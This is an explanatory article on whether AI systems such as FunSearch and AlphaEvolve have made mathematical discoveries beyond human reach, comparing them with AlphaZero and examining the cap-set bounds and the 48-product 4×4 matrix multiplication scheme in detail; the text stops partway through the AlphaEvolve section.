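# Have language models made discoveries in mathematics beyond human reach? The results of 2023 to 2026

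## What would count as an AlphaZero-style leap in mathematics?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large body of human writing. Since 2023, researchers have built systems around such models that produce new mathematics. The early results were larger examples of particular point sets, and by late 2026 the results included proofs of famous conjectures. It is harder to judge how much of this work lies beyond human reach than whether it is new. A result can be new simply because nobody had spent a week on the problem or run the right program on a large enough computer.

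AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and came to play them at a superhuman level, partly with methods that strong players had not used. The counterpart in mathematics would be a discovery leap, meaning a result that is new, that people were not going to reach by their own methods, and that matters. Each of these conditions needs a test, because they are much easier to assert than to show.

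### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete to surround territory. The board allows about 10^170 configurations, far too many for a program to work through. DeepMind's first strong Go program, AlphaGo, combined a search through possible moves with two neural networks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes these as a policy network, which selects moves, and a value network, which predicts the winner. DeepMind first trained the system on thousands of expert games so that it learned how people play. AlphaGo then played thousands of games against versions of itself and adjusted according to the outcomes, a trial-and-error method called reinforcement learning.

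Later versions of AlphaGo did not train on human games. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random moves, and after three days of training it beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, *p*, and an estimate of the final result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A tree search then plays out many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried, and returns a revised set of move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game in this way. When the game ends with result *z*, training pushes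 *v* towards *z* and *p* towards π, by minimising (z − v)² − π·log p plus a small penalty on large weights. The network learns to predict the search's results without searching, which gives the next search better starting estimates.

AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, although DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. The fully trained version played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so raw speed does not explain the result. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had independently arrived at each of the 12 most popular human openings.

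AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, played Move 37 in March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. It left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed one just beneath a lone white stone elsewhere. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report that the commentators could not begin to evaluate the move. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo a few months before, said it was "not a human move". Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1. People still cite the move because few episodes in AI combine an exact moment, a probability, baffled experts and a win.

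Unlike AlphaZero, a language model starts with human methods, because its training text includes a great deal of published mathematics. Developers often add reinforcement learning to produce a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, but how far that training accounts for the discoveries is a separate question. A mathematical result also can't be judged instantly, as a finished game of Go can. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, a Google DeepMind paper, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) point out that mathematicians agree on axioms and valid deductions much as players agree on a starting position and legal moves. But only a handful of specialists may be able to judge a given piece of research, and peer review typically takes more than a year. The true analogue of AlphaZero would be the "MathZero" that *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of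 Mathematics* (2026) envisions, a system that starts from the foundations alone and has to rediscover all of human mathematics.

### The forms a result can take

A construction is an explicit object, such as a set of points, whose existence proves something, often a bound (a limit on how large or small some quantity can be). *FrontierMath*, a collection of unsolved problems from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, includes a typical case about Ramsey numbers. Take some points, link every pair, and colour each link red or blue. The Ramsey number of two patterns is the smallest number of points at which every colouring must contain the first pattern in red or the second in blue. A single colouring on 4n − 2 points that avoids both patterns proves that the Ramsey number is greater than 4n − 2. An upper bound requires a proof that every colouring on some number of points contains at least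 one of the patterns in its specified colour.

Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of four fifth powers. A computer search in the 1960s refuted this by finding a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, described the episode to Epoch AI as a precursor of today's AI tools. He also mentioned Euler's similar conjecture about fourth powers, which Noam Elkies settled in 1988 by finding a clever way to make the search feasible on the computers of the day. For sixty years, computers have been finding mathematical objects that people had missed, so a language model has to do more than that for its work to count as a leap.

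A short program can usually check a construction or a counterexample. Proofs are harder to check, so mathematicians increasingly write them in Lean, a formal language with software that checks every step. A complete proof that passes this check, called a Lean certificate, establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem.

### Three criteria and their tests

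Novelty means that the result, its method or its central idea did not exist before. A record-sized object found with a decades-old search technique is new only at the level of the result. The test is to search the literature and then state which level the claim reaches.

That search can be difficult. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind well over a thousand questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues online. Feng and colleagues ran an AI agent on the ones that the catalogue listed as open. One of its correct answers followed from an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled an Erdős problem. Language models also pose a problem that AlphaZero did not, because they can reproduce a proof from their training text without attribution. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They checked the agent's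 logs for solutions copied from the literature, but this check could not rule out that the model had absorbed a solution in training. They therefore treat their classification as, at best, an upper bound on novelty.

A result counts as beyond human reach if there is evidence that people, with the tools they had, would not have found it in reasonable time. No single observation can prove this, because it is a claim about what would have happened without the model. The first evidence to check is the record of past attempts. The mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath estimated how many colleagues had seriously tried each problem, with answers from 2–4 up to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-placed person would need, working full time, to have an even chance of solving it, with answers from 1–4 weeks up to 3–10 years. Many warned that the time estimates might be no better than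 noise. The head counts are probably more useful, because they separate problems that people tried and failed to solve from problems that nobody had seriously tried. A problem's age alone does not show which kind it is. Feng and colleagues concluded that many Erdős problems had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty".

Work done after the announcement can be better evidence of whether a result was beyond human reach. If somebody obtains the same bound within weeks using ordinary optimisation software, people could have found it earlier. A quick human proof is weaker evidence, because a proof is easier to find once people know that an answer exists and roughly what it looks like. An AI system might also succeed where people had lacked only the budget for computing power. Epoch AI warned in advance that a company might solve a problem with less insight than expected by devoting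 a supercomputer-month to a well-designed search, since most open problems have never had industrial-scale resources behind them.

The remaining evidence is how experts react to the argument. If they recognise every step as standard, they could have found the proof themselves. Litt told Epoch AI that the best way to judge difficulty may be to look at the structure of the finished proof, but he called this a little dangerous because it leads to moving the goalposts. Almost any proof looks easier once one has read it. A fair rule is to count familiarity against a result only where experts can name the earlier work that contains the step. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* suggests training a language model only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with those of humans, which would be a cleaner test, at least in principle.

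Significance is how much the result matters to other mathematics. Experts can rate it immediately, but a better measure is whether other mathematicians later extend the result or borrow its method. Such use takes years to show, so results from 2026 have to be judged almost entirely by ratings. Ratings are most trustworthy when experts give them before anyone has solved the problem, because their opinion of the solution can't affect the rating.

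### Existing scales

FrontierMath sorts its problems into four tiers: "moderately interesting", "solid result", "major advance" and "breakthrough". The Ramsey construction is in the lowest tier. One major advance would be a degree-23 polynomial whose symmetries form the group M₂₃, the only one of the 26 "sporadic" simple groups for which nobody has found such a polynomial. One breakthrough would be a method for deciding whether a given knot can be undone by changing a single crossing. Contributors assign the tier while the problem is still open, and Epoch AI describes the collection as "essentially a preregistration" of how interesting the problems are. Every problem must have an answer that an ordinary program can check, which biases the collection towards finding concrete objects rather than building theories. Epoch AI considered asking for Lean proofs instead but decided against it, partly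 because many fields had no formal foundations in Lean yet and partly because models might exploit bugs in it.

The tiers do not cover novelty of method, which Epoch AI considers separately. Its *About FrontierMath* (2026) reported in July that even the most impressive AI contributions had so far applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. That judgement predates the proofs of the following autumn.

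Feng and colleagues grade results after the fact for autonomy and significance. For autonomy, H means primarily human work, C means a collaboration in which both sides contributed something essential, and A means the core content came from the AI. Significance runs from 0 to 4. Level 0 is suitable for an olympiad or a doctoral student's exercise sheet, Level 1 is new but too slight for a research paper, Level 2 is publishable, Level 3 belongs in one of the top five general journals, and Level 4 is comparable to the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They deliberately made Level 2 wide enough to include the vast majority of professional papers, so that nobody has to rank colleagues. Developers grading their own system have an obvious interest in the outcome, but these grades are modest. None of their results went above Level 2, and four of the solutions to Erdős problems received an A0.

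Autonomy affects how to interpret the three criteria, though it is not one of them. If a person supplied the decisive idea, that idea was within human reach.

Neither scale measures unreachability directly. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from chess, where Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They treated a chess concept as a direction in the network's internal activations, and found candidates by contrasting the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. Then they filtered. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on example positions, picked the full version's move more often in positions it had not seen. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. For novelty, they took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's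 games and as many from human games, and asked how well each set could reconstruct the concept:

novelty score = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

A concept passed only if it could be reconstructed with less error from AlphaZero's games than from human games, however many components the reconstruction used. This test removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The score is inherently limited because it represents human play only through AlphaZero's own network.

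Four grandmasters then tried puzzles that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%. The evidence is only suggestive, because each stage had just 12 or 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to a single puzzle, and no comparison group practised on ordinary positions. In one example, AlphaZero put a bishop on a square where a pawn would immediately chase it away, while the grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its eventual square. The detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened Black's king and made a later queen sacrifice work. Provoking a pawn like this is an old trick, but according to Schut and colleagues, the sacrifice it prepared may have been new. So an idea can lie outside human practice even when most of its parts are familiar,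 and people can still learn it from a few examples.

| Scale | What it grades | Grades | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open problems, before a solution | Four tiers of significance | Contributing mathematicians |
| Feng and colleagues | Finished results | Autonomy H, C, A; significance 0 to 4 | The developers' own mathematicians |
| Schut and colleagues | Concepts inside AlphaZero | Novelty score, plus a teaching test | Computation, then four grandmasters |

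### Scoring move 37

Move 37 was novel in some respects but not in others. Fan Hui had never seen a person play it, and Google Arts & Culture quotes the verdict that it "goes against all conventional teaching". But according to the Wired report that Snell quotes, the move might have made sense in another situation. So the type of move already existed, and the new part was the judgement that it belonged there, at that point in the game. The method behind it, networks that improve through self-play and guide a search, was new to Go at this strength.

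The one-in-10,000 figure is an estimate of how often a human player would choose that move at that turn. It measures surprise, not whether players would have arrived at the idea after another decade of study. Lee Sedol himself played move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, and Google gave that move the same odds. There is a good case that the idea was beyond human reach, but it rests on the history of the game. People had played Go for more than 2,500 years with conventional teaching against it, and before AlphaGo the strongest Go software had only reached amateur level.

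The move was significant because it helped AlphaGo win a game against one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo also influenced later play. KQED, citing Wired, reported that Ke Jie, then among the very top players, had adopted some of its tactics. But this is evidence of the significance of AlphaGo's play as a whole, to which the move contributed only a part. A single brilliant move is therefore a weaker standard than AlphaZero's whole body of play, which held up over hundreds of games against the best available opponents.

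Mathematical results meet some of the criteria and fail others more often than results in Go, where winning settles most arguments. A solution to a neglected Erdős problem can be entirely new even though anyone who tried could easily have found it. Writing certain integers as sums of three cubes is out of reach without enormous computing power, but Litt told Epoch AI that it is questionable how far a few more cases constitute progress. A forgotten proof that a model finds in an old journal may matter a good deal without being new. Mathematicians rate finding an M₂₃ polynomial as a major advance because it appears to require a conceptual approach. If a lucky search produced one, a program could confirm it quickly and the polynomial would certainly be new, but the result would lack much of what made the problem worth solving.

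## How did FunSearch find larger cap sets, and what was new about them?

In December 2023, a team from Google DeepMind and two universities published FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an evaluator, a program that scores whatever the model writes. Google DeepMind (2023) announced its results as the first discoveries made in open mathematical problems using a language model. The best known concern cap sets, which are collections of points with no three on a line. Such sets are easy to check, so judging the results means asking how hard the sets were to find and how much they matter.

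### Cap sets and their growth rate

A cap set is a set of points, with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Coordinates are added modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 1. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their sum is zero in every coordinate, which happens when the three values in each coordinate are either all equal or all different.

In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Leaving out each point in turn and adding the other three gives (2,2), (2,1), (1,2) and (1,1), none of which is (0,0). More generally, the 2^n points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set in n dimensions, because three different points on a line must take the values 0, 1 and 2 in at least one coordinate.

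Larger cap sets exist from three dimensions on, but mathematicians know the maximum size only up to dimension six. The maximum sizes for dimensions one through six are 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112. The eight-dimensional space contains 6,561 points. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, who introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, put the size of the search space at around 3^1600, which is too large to search exhaustively.

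Mathematicians also study how fast the maximum size of a cap set grows as the dimension rises, and they call the long-run growth factor per dimension the capacity. If A and B are cap sets, writing each point of A in front of each point of B produces another cap set, so the sizes multiply while the dimensions add. A cap set of c^n points in n dimensions therefore guarantees a capacity of at least c. The 112-point cap set in six dimensions gives a lower bound of 112^(1/6), or about 2.196. Jordan Ellenberg, who later joined the FunSearch team, and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that the capacity is at most about 2.756.

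### How the search works

FunSearch uses program search, in which the model writes and revises part of a program that generates the points, rather than listing the points itself. People write most of the program beforehand. This fixed part, the skeleton, is a greedy algorithm that considers every point in order of priority, from highest to lowest, and adds it to the set unless it would complete a line with two points already there. The model rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities.

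At the start, this function returns zero for every point. The skeleton then takes the points in dictionary order and keeps only those made up of 0s and 1s, because any point containing a 2 completes a line with two earlier points, the ones obtained by changing its 2s to 0s and to 1s. In eight dimensions that makes 256 points. The task is to find a better order. Since the skeleton rejects any point that would complete a line, even a poor priority function yields a valid cap set, though a small one. The size of the set is therefore a finely graded score, so the search can build on small improvements.

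In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions and puts them in a prompt as versions 0 and 1, with the worse one first. The prompt then gives the heading of an empty version 2, and the model writes the code for it. The model was Codey, which Google built on PaLM 2 and trained further on code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues kept its weights fixed during the search. The evaluator then runs the new function inside the skeleton, within limits of 30 seconds and two gigabytes of memory, and records the size of the resulting cap set. Functions that crash or run out of time are discarded.

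The surviving functions go into a database with ten separate populations, or islands. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from one of the other five. This prevents one mediocre idea from taking over the search. Within an island, programs with identical scores form a cluster, and FunSearch chooses cluster *i*, with score *s*, with probability proportional to exp(*s*/T). T falls steadily as programs accumulate and jumps back up after every 30,000, so the search alternates between strongly favouring the best programs and choosing weaker ones more often. Within a cluster, FunSearch is more likely to choose shorter programs.

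The published results took on the order of a million samples from the model. FunSearch used the scores only to choose which programs the model saw next, so the search involved no reinforcement learning, unlike AlphaZero's training on the results of its games.

### Reading the 512-point set

In dimensions three to seven, FunSearch matched the best known sizes. In dimension eight, it found a cap set of 512 points. The previous record, 496, depended on a complicated way of combining smaller cap sets, which FunSearch did not use. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. The maximum may be higher, since *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (2026) reports an upper bound of 771 for eight dimensions, proved by computer search.

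The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes how the researchers worked out the set's structure. They looked at the points in the order the program had added them. The first 128 had no zero coordinates, the next 256 had exactly four non-zero coordinates, and the last 128 had five non-zero coordinates. A cap set has no natural order, so this pattern was visible only because a program had produced the points one after another.

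The set contained half of the 256 points with no zeros. The researchers got a hint about which half from the code, where a point's priority depended heavily on whether coordinate 1 equals coordinate 7, whether 2 equals 6, and whether 3 equals 5, with the coordinates numbered 0 to 7. The points in the set were exactly those for which at least two of these equalities hold. The researchers used similar rules for the rest and wrote out the whole set as a union of four families of 128 points.

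This description closely resembles that of the Hill cap, the optimal 112-point set in six dimensions, which dates from 1973. The Hill cap consists of 32 points without zeros, selected by a similar mirror rule, and 80 points with three non-zero coordinates. So the 512-point set was new, but its construction is of a recognisable kind. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective account, it was unclear beforehand whether optimal cap sets have short descriptions.

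### From admissible sets to a better capacity bound

The 512-point set did not improve the lower bound on the capacity. Its rate is 512^(1/8), about 2.18, which is below both the Hill cap's 2.196 and the record at the time, 2.2180. FunSearch improved the bound by searching for a different object, an admissible set.

An admissible set is a set of vectors that describes how to combine small cap sets more cleverly than by multiplying them. Its vectors also have entries 0, 1 and 2, but here the entries label three small cap sets, A₀, A₁ and A₂. For example, in the admissible set containing (0,2,2), (1,0,2) and (1,1,0), the vector (0,2,2) represents all points made of a block from A₀, then a block from A₂, then another from A₂. The other two vectors work in the same way, and the final set is the union of all three families of points.

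The small cap sets must satisfy two conditions. No line may take one point from each of them, and no line may take two points from A₀ and one from either of the others. Suppose three points of the union, one from each family, lay on a line. Their middle blocks would come from A₂, A₀ and A₁ and would also sum to zero, which the first condition rules out. If two of the points came from the same family, both would use A₀ in some block where the third did not, which the second condition rules out.

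In general, all vectors in an admissible set have length n and the same number w of non-zero entries, and no two have their non-zero entries in exactly the same places. Any three vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2. If every possible choice of w places occurs, the set is full-size and is written I(n, w). The three vectors above form an I(3, 2). Larger admissible sets can give better bounds.

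Yves Edel used an I(10, 5) in 2004 to get a lower bound of 2.2173. Tyrrell's *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (2022) raised it to 2.2180 with an I(11, 7) found by a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy many yes-or-no constraints at once. FunSearch, again using a greedy approach, found an I(12, 7), which raised the bound to 2.2184.

The researchers then read the function's code. It went through the twelve coordinates but used only the remainder when each coordinate's number was divided by 4, which sorted the coordinates into four groups of three, such as 0, 4 and 8. To make the pattern easier to see, the team ran FunSearch again with a slightly different score that deducted a tiny amount for every high-priority vector the skeleton rejected. The new function was longer but clearer. The researchers suspected that rotating the entries within any group would leave the admissible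 set unchanged, and they confirmed this with a check.

The researchers guessed that larger sets with this symmetry existed and rewrote the skeleton to search only for those. A group of three entries has 27 possible values, but the symmetry leaves only seven usable types. In 24 dimensions, this cuts the candidates from 3^24, about 282 billion, to 7^8, about 5.8 million. The restricted search found a full-size I(15, 10), which gives a lower bound of 2.2194. It then found a partial set in 24 dimensions, with w = 17, containing 237,984 of a possible 346,104 vectors. This set raises the bound to 2.2202.

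The new lower bound on the size of the largest cap set grows slightly faster than the previous one, gaining a factor of two on it about every 700 dimensions. The improvement was about three times the size of Tyrrell's advance on Edel, but it closed less than half a percent of the gap to the upper bound, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledged that the gap remained large.

The same method worked on a few related problems. One was the Shannon capacity of a cycle of 11 nodes, which concerns sending messages without error over a noisy channel. FunSearch found a set of 754 codewords, beating the record of 748. It also improved two bounds on sets of points that avoid right-angled "corners", and it found rules for packing items into bins that beat the usual ones on the test data. FunSearch works in Python. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) notes that DeepMind's successor system, AlphaEvolve,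 can write code in any programming language.

### What each part of the system contributed

To see which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and gave each version five attempts at the symmetric I(15, 10), which has 3,003 vectors. The complete system succeeded twice. It succeeded once when each prompt included only one earlier program instead of two. The versions with a single island, without the skeleton, or without feeding good programs back into the prompt failed every time, and the last two did worst. Five attempts are too few to show that two successes are meaningfully better than one, but removing the skeleton or the feedback made the results much worse.

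The team also tried replacing the language model with StarCoder, a free model with 15 billion parameters. It never completed the set, but its partial sets were still large enough to beat the earlier capacity bound. Random code edits, drawn from a list of operations that the researchers had written by hand, did worse. Even after more than 50 million programs, no run came closer than 240 vectors to the full set. So the language model's ability to write plausible code helped a good deal, though the random edits did better than the team had expected.

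A stronger model does not seem to help much. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which applied FunSearch to a different combinatorial problem, reports no improvement in occasional trials with larger models, and puts the total cost of its FunSearch experiments at roughly $10. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *X-evolve* that the choice of model had limited effect as long as the model could follow instructions. One would expect better models to do noticeably better if the results depended on the model's mathematical understanding. Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves doubted that the model used much context about the problem, and described it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

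### The records since 2023

Others have since beaten FunSearch's capacity bound, but papers have given different figures for the record. Less than a year after FunSearch, *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024) credited Eric Naslund with 2.2208. Yet *Algebraic capsets* (Grace and Voloch, February 2026) still cited FunSearch's 2.2202, and *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, June 2026) gave the record as 2.2203, from X-evolve. If the credit to Naslund is right, X-evolve improved on FunSearch but did not set a record.

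X-evolve, by Zhai and colleagues, also searches with a language model. The model marks parts of its own program as adjustable and suggests several alternatives for each, and an ordinary search then tries combinations of them. One program can stand for about 10^15 variants, so X-evolve needs up to 100 times fewer calls to the model. It also matched FunSearch's 512 points in dimension eight. But its prompt included a hint about mirrored and neighbouring coordinates, and Zhai and colleagues found that such hints helped greatly. FunSearch started without one, so the numbers of calls are not directly comparable.

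The largest increase came in November 2026, when Lu (2026) proved a lower bound of 2.2292 in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*. This improved on the 2.22175 that Naslund had announced in September by about 0.0075, more than three times what FunSearch had added in 2023.

Lu's construction allows its small building blocks to contain lines, whereas older constructions required the blocks to be cap sets. A system of labels ensures that any three points on a line share the same arrangement of blocks, and cap sets chosen within each arrangement then eliminate the remaining lines. The construction repeats, adding 1,000 dimensions at each level, and exact integer arithmetic certifies the final number.

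One of its ingredients is FunSearch's 512-point set. Lu deletes one coordinate, which makes some pairs of points coincide, and uses the 160 places where this happens to build the seven-dimensional blocks. The set did not improve the capacity bound on its own, but three years later it helped produce a much better one.

| Year | Lower bound on the capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.2173 | Edel |
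| 2022 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell |
| 2023 | 2.2202 | FunSearch |
| 2024 | 2.2208 | Naslund |
| 2025 | 2.2203 | X-evolve |
| September 2026 | 2.22175 | Naslund |
| November 2026 | 2.2292 | Lu |

### Was it only brute force?

A sceptic could say that FunSearch merely tried a million programs until one worked. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024), a philosophical paper, points out that each cap-set result came from finding a single finite object. The lower bound on the capacity then followed from Edel's theory.

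FunSearch drew a million samples, a tiny number compared with the 3^1600 possibilities, so its search was not literally brute force. It could succeed with so few because short programs can describe only fairly regular objects, and good cap sets turned out to be regular. The I(12, 7) runs are good evidence for this. Three of the five found a full-size set, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of full-size I(12, 7) sets are.

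The better reply to the sceptic is that people learned something from the output. A bare list of vectors would have given the same bound of 2.2184, but people would have found it much harder to spot the symmetry that made the bounds of 2.2194 and 2.2202 possible. This reply has limits, because people still had to recognise the symmetry, check it and rebuild the search around it. Readable programs also don't necessarily contain a general rule. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* notes that programs evolved for particular cases tend not to work well on others.

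FunSearch outperformed a modern SAT solver on the unrestricted problem. The researchers ran the solver as 1,024 parallel jobs of at least 50 hours each. Without extra help, it found an I(9, 5) but not an I(10, 6), while FunSearch reached I(12, 7). With Tyrrell's hand-made constraints, the solver reached I(11, 7). FunSearch reached I(15, 10) only with the help of the symmetry, and the researchers did not report giving the solver the same symmetry. The test therefore does not show whether a conventional solver could have found the record sets once somebody had thought of that restriction.

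### FunSearch against the three criteria

Both results improved on published records, so they were new and the model cannot have copied them from its training text. The symmetry of admissible sets was apparently a new idea too, though people formulated the concept from an example that FunSearch supplied. The method of deriving a capacity bound from admissible sets was two decades old.

The case that the results were beyond human reach is weak. In its favour, the cap set problem was well known: Terence Tao once called it "perhaps my favourite open question", and progress on the lower bound had been very slow. Tyrrell had written in 2022 that computer searches for admissible sets might bring small improvements but probably no significant ones, and FunSearch's gain was small enough to fit that forecast. A run of two million samples cost an estimated $800 to $1,400, so a shortage of computing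 power had not held people back. But Naslund's bound came within a year, and the 512-point set appears related to one from 1973. That resemblance is easier to see afterwards, though, and nobody had found the set in the meantime.

The improvement to the capacity bound is modest, but the importance of the 512-point set may be growing now that Lu has built on it. Hametner and Tyrrell have also proved that products of a single cap set can never give the true capacity, because some higher-dimensional set always gives a better bound. Finding another record-sized example therefore can't establish the capacity. Their own construction would improve the 2.2203 bound only in the 452nd decimal place.

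## How did AlphaEvolve multiply 4×4 matrices in 48 steps, and could people have done it?

In May 2025, Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications. The standard fast method dates from 1969 and needs 49. A saving on small matrices carries over to large ones, and people had looked for this one for decades. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) described it in *AlphaEvolve* as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. However, a researcher using conventional numerical methods had announced a similar scheme six months earlier.

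### Why one multiplication matters

In the ordinary method for 2×2 matrices, each entry of the result is a sum of two products, such as c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Four entries therefore take eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven:

p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂), p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁, p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂),

p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁), p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

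Adding and subtracting these products then gives all four entries. For example, p₁ + p₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which simplifies to c₁₂.

The entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, and Strassen's formulas work on blocks because they never swap the order of a product (for matrices, XY and YX usually differ). Each of the seven block products takes seven multiplications, so the total is 49, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. Larger matrices can be split into blocks repeatedly in the same way. Strassen's method needs more additions, but adding large blocks takes much less work than multiplying them, so for large matrices the number of multiplications determines how fast the total work grows. For n×n matrices, it grows roughly as n^2.807 instead of n³, where 2.807 is log₄ 49.

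With 48 products, the exponent becomes log₄ 48, or about 2.792, down 0.015. For matrices with 1,024 rows, which take five levels of splitting, the new scheme uses about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Halving the number of multiplications would take 34 levels and matrices with about 3 × 10²⁰ rows.

### The decomposition behind a scheme

Every scheme of this kind has the form

AB = L₁(A)R₁(B)P₁ + L₂(A)R₂(B)P₂ + … + Lᵣ(A)Rᵣ(B)Pᵣ

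Here each L is a weighted sum of the entries of A, each R is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and each P is a fixed matrix that puts the product of L and R in the right positions in the result. In the first term of Strassen's scheme, L is a₁₁, R is b₁₂ − b₂₂, and P has a 1 in the two positions where p₁ contributes. Each term requires one multiplication.

The matrix multiplication tensor is a table of numbers that records which pairs of entries from the two matrices contribute to which entries of the result. Its rank is the smallest number of products a scheme can use. For 4×4 matrices the table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries, of which 64 are 1 and the rest 0. A scheme with 48 products has 2,304 coefficients, which must satisfy one equation for every entry of the table. These are called the Brent equations, and solutions are hard to find. Even for 3×3 matrices nobody knows the rank, and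 the best known scheme uses 23 products.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic loop, in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them, but it works on whole programs. A person supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator. In each round, AlphaEvolve takes one program from its database as the parent and several others as inspiration. It puts them in a prompt with their scores and any background the person has added, such as equations or papers. One of Google's Gemini models replies with edits, each of which specifies a passage of code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the new program, and stores it with its scores.

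The fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplies better ones. Neither model's weights change during the search, so progress accumulates in the database. The database has separate islands, as in FunSearch, and is also designed to keep different kinds of program so that one successful approach doesn't crowd out the rest. The evaluator can start with easy tests and run those that need more computation only if a program does well.

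FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, and each test had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and run tests for hours on many chips at once. It can use 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate because it needs thousands of suggestions from the language model, where FunSearch needed millions. Using a stronger model also improves AlphaEvolve's results, which was not true of FunSearch.

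The researchers removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see which ones mattered for matrix multiplication. One version gave the model the same initial program every time instead of earlier successes. Others left out the background information, stopped AlphaEvolve from improving its own prompts, let the model change only one function, or used a single small model. All five did significantly worse than the complete system.

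Each version in these tests had only three runs, and the published score is an average over many matrix sizes, so it is unclear which parts AlphaEvolve needed to reach 48. The FunSearch team had tried replacing the language model with random code edits, but the AlphaEvolve tests included no such comparison. They show that a better model helps, but not how well an ordinary program for tuning the same code would have done.

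### What the language model wrote

The language model did not write down the 48 products. AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical optimiser, and the optimiser found them.

The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard optimiser as a starting point. The optimiser begins with random coefficients for a chosen number of terms, measures how far the sum of those terms is from the multiplication tensor, and repeatedly adjusts every coefficient in the direction that reduces the error. It can get stuck at coefficients that are nearly right but can't improve further, or end with long decimals that satisfy the equations only approximately.

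The evolved program addresses both problems. It adds random noise to the coefficients and to the target, sometimes replaces coefficients at random, and limits large values with a threshold that rises and falls in cycles. A penalty that grows during the run pushes the coefficients towards whole numbers and halves. This was only partly the model's idea, since the researchers had asked for nearly whole-number solutions in the prompt. The evaluator rounds the coefficients to the nearest whole number or half, so a successful scheme is exact.

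AlphaEvolve scored each optimiser by the smallest number of terms it reached and by the share of random starts that reached it. An optimiser could therefore improve its second score by becoming more reliable, even before it found anything new. The program that found the 48-term scheme was the result of 15 rounds of changes.

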